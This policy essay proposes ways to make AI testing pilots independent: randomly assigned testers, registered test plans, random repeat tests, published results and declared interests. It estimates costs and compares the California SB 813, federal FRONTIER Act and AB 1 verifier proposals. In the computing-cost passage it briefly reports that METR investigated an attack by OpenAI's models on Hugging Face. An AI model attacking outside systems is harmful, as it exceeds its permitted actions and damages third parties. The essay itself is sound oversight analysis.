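It would cost IMDA almost nothing to publish participants' reasons for skipping parts of the Starter Kit. Other changes that would make a pilot more independent take money or staff time, and some may discourage companies from taking part. Five of these would suit a small voluntary programme: the sponsor could assign and pay the testers, register test plans in advance, repeat some of the tests, publish results by default, and require testers and advisers to declare their interests.

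### Assigned testers and a common fund

In Singapore, the deployer picks the tester and negotiates any fee. A sponsor could instead keep a list of qualified testers, draw one at random for each application and pay it a flat fee from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. The tester's fee for that job would not depend on whether it reported a serious fault.

A purely random draw would work badly for AI. Gujarat's auditors all took much the same readings, so it mattered little which one was drawn, but a firm that specialises in hostile prompts may be a poor choice for checking medical summaries. The sponsor could shortlist three firms with the right skills and draw one at random. The deployer could object to a firm if it gave a reason, such as that the firm also works for a competitor. In some fields there may be only one suitable firm, and the sponsor would have to use it.

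The tester might still hope that the deployer will hire it later, and only a temporary ban on such contracts would prevent this. The tester would also depend on the sponsor for its next assignment, so it might hesitate to criticise the pilot. To reduce this dependence, a public audit office or a university could hold the fund instead of the agency that promotes the programme.

### Registered test plans

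Before testing starts, the tester would file a dated plan with the sponsor. The plan would name the application version, the risks to test, and the risks left out and why. It would also set the measures, the source and number of test cases, and the passing score. The deployer then couldn't choose the passing score after seeing the result, or repeat the test and report only the best attempt. Readers would also notice a missing result, such as the rate at which Philips's automated judge caught planted errors. A tester that wants to keep its attacks secret could publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code computed from the file, and show the file to a reviewer later.

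The evidence for registration comes mostly from psychology and medicine. Some psychology journals offer *registered reports*. Before the researchers collect their data, the journal reviews the study's plan and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis each one tested. The ordinary papers reported support for it 96% of the time, and the registered reports 44%.

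Part of the gap probably reflects differences in the kinds of studies compared. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier research, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt a hypothesis. But even among the registered reports of original research, only half found support for the hypothesis. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a fixed plan from that of guaranteed publication, since registered reports have both. A pilot that registered its plans but kept its results private might get only a small part of the benefit.

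Large medical trials show a similar pattern. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register that measure in advance. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain all of the drop.

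Registration does little if nobody compares the report with the plan. A team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes badly enough to need a letter of correction. A pilot's sponsor would therefore have to check each report against its plan, which is feasible with 17 systems.

A registered plan can leave room for unscripted testing, which testers might say they need because an odd answer often leads an expert to a fault that nobody thought to look for. The tester could report what it found this way under a separate heading, so readers would know not to treat those findings as a failure rate.

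### Repeating a random share of the tests

Back-checks would partly make up for the secrecy of Singapore's results. A second tester would repeat some of the tests, and the first tester wouldn't know in advance which ones.

AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution readings in one respect, because a tester can save every answer. A second tester could rescore a sample of the saved answers to see whether the first was lenient, and run its own new cases to see whether the original ones were too easy. However, the same application can give different answers to the same question, and the deployer may have updated it since the first test. The deployer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the tested version, or the second tester would have to start within days.

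Small tests also make honest disagreement hard to tell from cheating. Suppose the first tester reports a 2% failure rate and the second reports 5%. Chance could easily explain the gap if each ran 100 cases, but with 300 cases each, it would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20.

Back-checks on one system in five could still deter a dishonest tester. In the earlier invented example, where a tester had £50,000 of business at stake, hiding a fault paid off if the chance of exposure was below 10%. If the sponsor repeated four of 17 tests, each tester would face a 24% chance of a repeat. Hiding the fault would then be unprofitable only if a repeat exposed it at least 43% of the time.

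### Publication by default

Before applications opened, the sponsor would announce that it would publish every result and name the deployer. The tester would send its report to the sponsor and the deployer at the same time, so that nobody could soften it before the sponsor saw it. The deployer would then have perhaps 30 days to correct factual errors and write a reply, which the sponsor would publish with the report. If the tester found a weakness that an attacker could use, the sponsor would withhold the details for 90 days while the deployer fixed it.

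The deployer could ask the sponsor to remove trade secrets, but the sponsor would decide. The published version would state what kind of information the sponsor had removed and why.

A published figure can mislead too. A newspaper might report "no failures in 100 tests" as proof that a product is safe, even though its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The sponsor could require each report to give the number of tests and the range of plausible failure rates next to the headline figure.

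### Public declarations of interest

A public register would be the cheapest of the five changes. It would list each tester's and adviser's shareholdings, recent work for the deployer, and job offers, along with any business the tester has with the sponsor. Australia's age-checking trial had such a register, and the FCA could publish the conflicts assessment it prepared for Advai's contract.

Disclosure alone is weak protection, though. In a laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some earned more when the guess was high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The experiment was very different from testing a bank's chatbot, but the result suggests that a register is more useful for keeping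 a conflicted tester off a job than for warning readers afterwards.

### What a redesigned pilot would cost

A rough estimate can start from Singapore's experience of 17 systems and 50 to 100 hours per test. All the other figures in the table are assumptions, including the rate of $200 an hour for every kind of specialist work. Repeating the tests for one in five of the 17 systems gives 3.4 repeat tests, which the estimate rounds up to four.

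| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests | 17 systems at 50 to 100 hours | $170,000 | $340,000 |
| Repeat tests | 4 systems at the same number of hours | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Registered plans | 5 hours per system to write the plan and check the report against it | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Publication | 10 hours per system for replies, redactions and editing | $34,000 | $34,000 |
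| Administration, including the draw and the register of interests | One employee for six months | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | | $321,000 | $531,000 |

The deployer, or a tester working for free, already bears the cost of the first tests. The changes add $151,000 to $191,000, or about $9,000 to $11,000 per system. A sponsor that took over payment would have to cover both the first tests and the changes. For comparison, the FCA's extended contract with Advai covers 15 places and is worth £374,080, or nearly $500,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

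The total depends most on the hourly rate. At $400 an hour, it would be between about $580,000 and $1 million. This estimate may be too high because Singapore's 50 to 100 hours include time spent by the deployer's own staff, whom the fund would not need to pay. However, an assigned tester would take longer to learn an application than one the deployer had worked with before, which could raise the cost.

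The estimate also leaves out computing, which costs little when a tester sends a chatbot a few hundred questions but can be very expensive in other work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the credits, so METR depended on the company it was investigating for a resource worth as much as the estimated cost of this entire redesigned pilot.

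### Whether companies would still volunteer

Money is therefore not the main obstacle for a government that already runs such a programme. Sponsors are more likely to object that companies volunteer only if their results stay private, and that nobody learns anything from a pilot without volunteers.

The AI Airlock is evidence against the first part of the objection. It names its participants and publishes figures about their products, yet it drew about 40 applications for its pilot and 51 for its second phase. NIST's face recognition tests also attract volunteers, even though NIST names the poor performers.

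The Airlock's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. All 51 second-phase applicants applied before the MHRA published its report on the pilot, so they could not know how much it would reveal. Most first-round applicants were small companies, which may value the publicity more than a large bank would. The published accounts are also fairly gentle, so companies might be less willing to face a report written by an outsider.

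The third phase is a better test because it opened in October 2026, after the MHRA had published detailed reports on both earlier phases. A sharp fall in applications would support the objection, although the new focus on monitoring could also cause one.

A sponsor could test directly whether publishing results deters companies from taking part. After 40 companies had applied, it could offer a random half of them a place with published results and the other half a place with private ones, then count how many in each group accepted. An experiment of this size would miss a small difference, but it would probably detect a drop in acceptance from 90% to 50%.

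The second part of the objection holds for a pilot with no volunteers, but publication is more likely to reduce the number of volunteers than to eliminate them. If half of Singapore's deployers had refused, eight or nine systems would have remained. The sponsors would have seen a narrower range of test methods, but the public would have learned much more.

A smaller group would probably also be skewed toward good results, because companies that expected bad ones would be the first to leave. Registered plans and back-checks would not reduce this bias, but governments could reduce it by entering their own systems. Changi General Hospital and NHS England both put tools through the pilots, and a health ministry could require its hospitals to accept publication of their results. A public buyer could also ask for a published test before it signs a contract, which would give private companies a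 reason to volunteer even if they disliked the terms.

The objection therefore seems strongest for large private companies with little to gain from publicity, such as the banks in AI Live Testing. With these companies, a sponsor might start with registered plans, back-checks and declared interests, none of which requires a company to publish a bad result.

### Licensed verifiers in American law

American legislators have been trying to require some of these changes, mostly for developers of the most advanced models. Several of their proposals rely on *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI.

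California has the first of these laws. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would initially have given companies civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system that an approved body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a non-profit that backed the bill, was promoting the same exchange of testing for legal protection in other states. Because companies would have chosen and paid their own verifiers, immunity would have given them a strong reason to look for a lenient one. Legislators weakened the protection and then removed it. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

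California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026, along with a law on registering AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). No company has to hire a verifier, but a state agency must publish criteria for choosing verifiers by 1 January 2028. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. Singapore's published accreditation criteria include neither point.

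The federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would be compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would require a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks.

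| Change | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned testers and a common fund | No. The company may pay its verifier, but not an amount that depends on the result | No. The developer retains its own verifier from those with a licence |
| Registered plans | Verifiers submit their proposed methods when they apply | Verifiers submit their methods for approval and can lose their licence for departing from them |
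| Repeat tests | None | The government may order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings |
| Published results | Verifiers report yearly on their methods, not on individual results | The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days |
| Declared interests | Verifiers report changes in their funding and governance | Verifiers report their funding to the government, and GAO reviews their independence every year |

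The FRONTIER Act has some good safeguards against softened reports. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to respond with its planned corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on them. The developer would redact the public version but would have to explain the redactions, and officials could review any that seemed too broad.

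The bill's provision for repeat tests is weaker than Gujarat's. The government would order repeats at its discretion rather than at random, and the clause doesn't require a different verifier to do them. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it would remove one of the penalties that could keep a verifier honest. The main remaining penalty would be the loss of its licence, which could happen if it approved inadequate safeguards.

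Supporters see competition as the system's strength. Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, while the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work is inadequate. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which licensed private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. But New York's garages were licensed too, and competition made them more lenient. Developers would choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so the government would have to detect lenient verifiers before it could punish them.

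Critics doubt that the government could carry out the FRONTIER Act's plan to license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill gives the official who would license verifiers many duties but does little to set up that official's office. The licensing rules alone would be due within 180 days. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in Accounting Today, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

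The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 as premature because AI auditing is still developing and official approval might favour particular methods too early. It also complained that the bill did not require verifiers to have minimum experience or recognised accreditation, and that courts' attention to audits could make a voluntary audit hard to refuse. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which verifiers might assess, and EY, which could become a verifier. Despite these interests, its complaint about qualifications is sound, because a verifier can be free of conflicts and still be bad at testing.

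The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. How serious this problem is may soon become clear in Illinois, where a new law requires developers of advanced models to undergo yearly outside audits. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet.

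The newest proposal, and the closest to assigned testers, is AB 1, which California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on advanced AI research and development. Because the state would assign the evaluators, companies couldn't pick lenient ones. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that public accountability can't depend on what companies choose to share.

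The federal FRONTIER Act could block California from sending evaluators to AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits for catastrophic risk. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill. A single national rule that lets the company pick its own verifier would probably suit it better than an evaluator sent by California.

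The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
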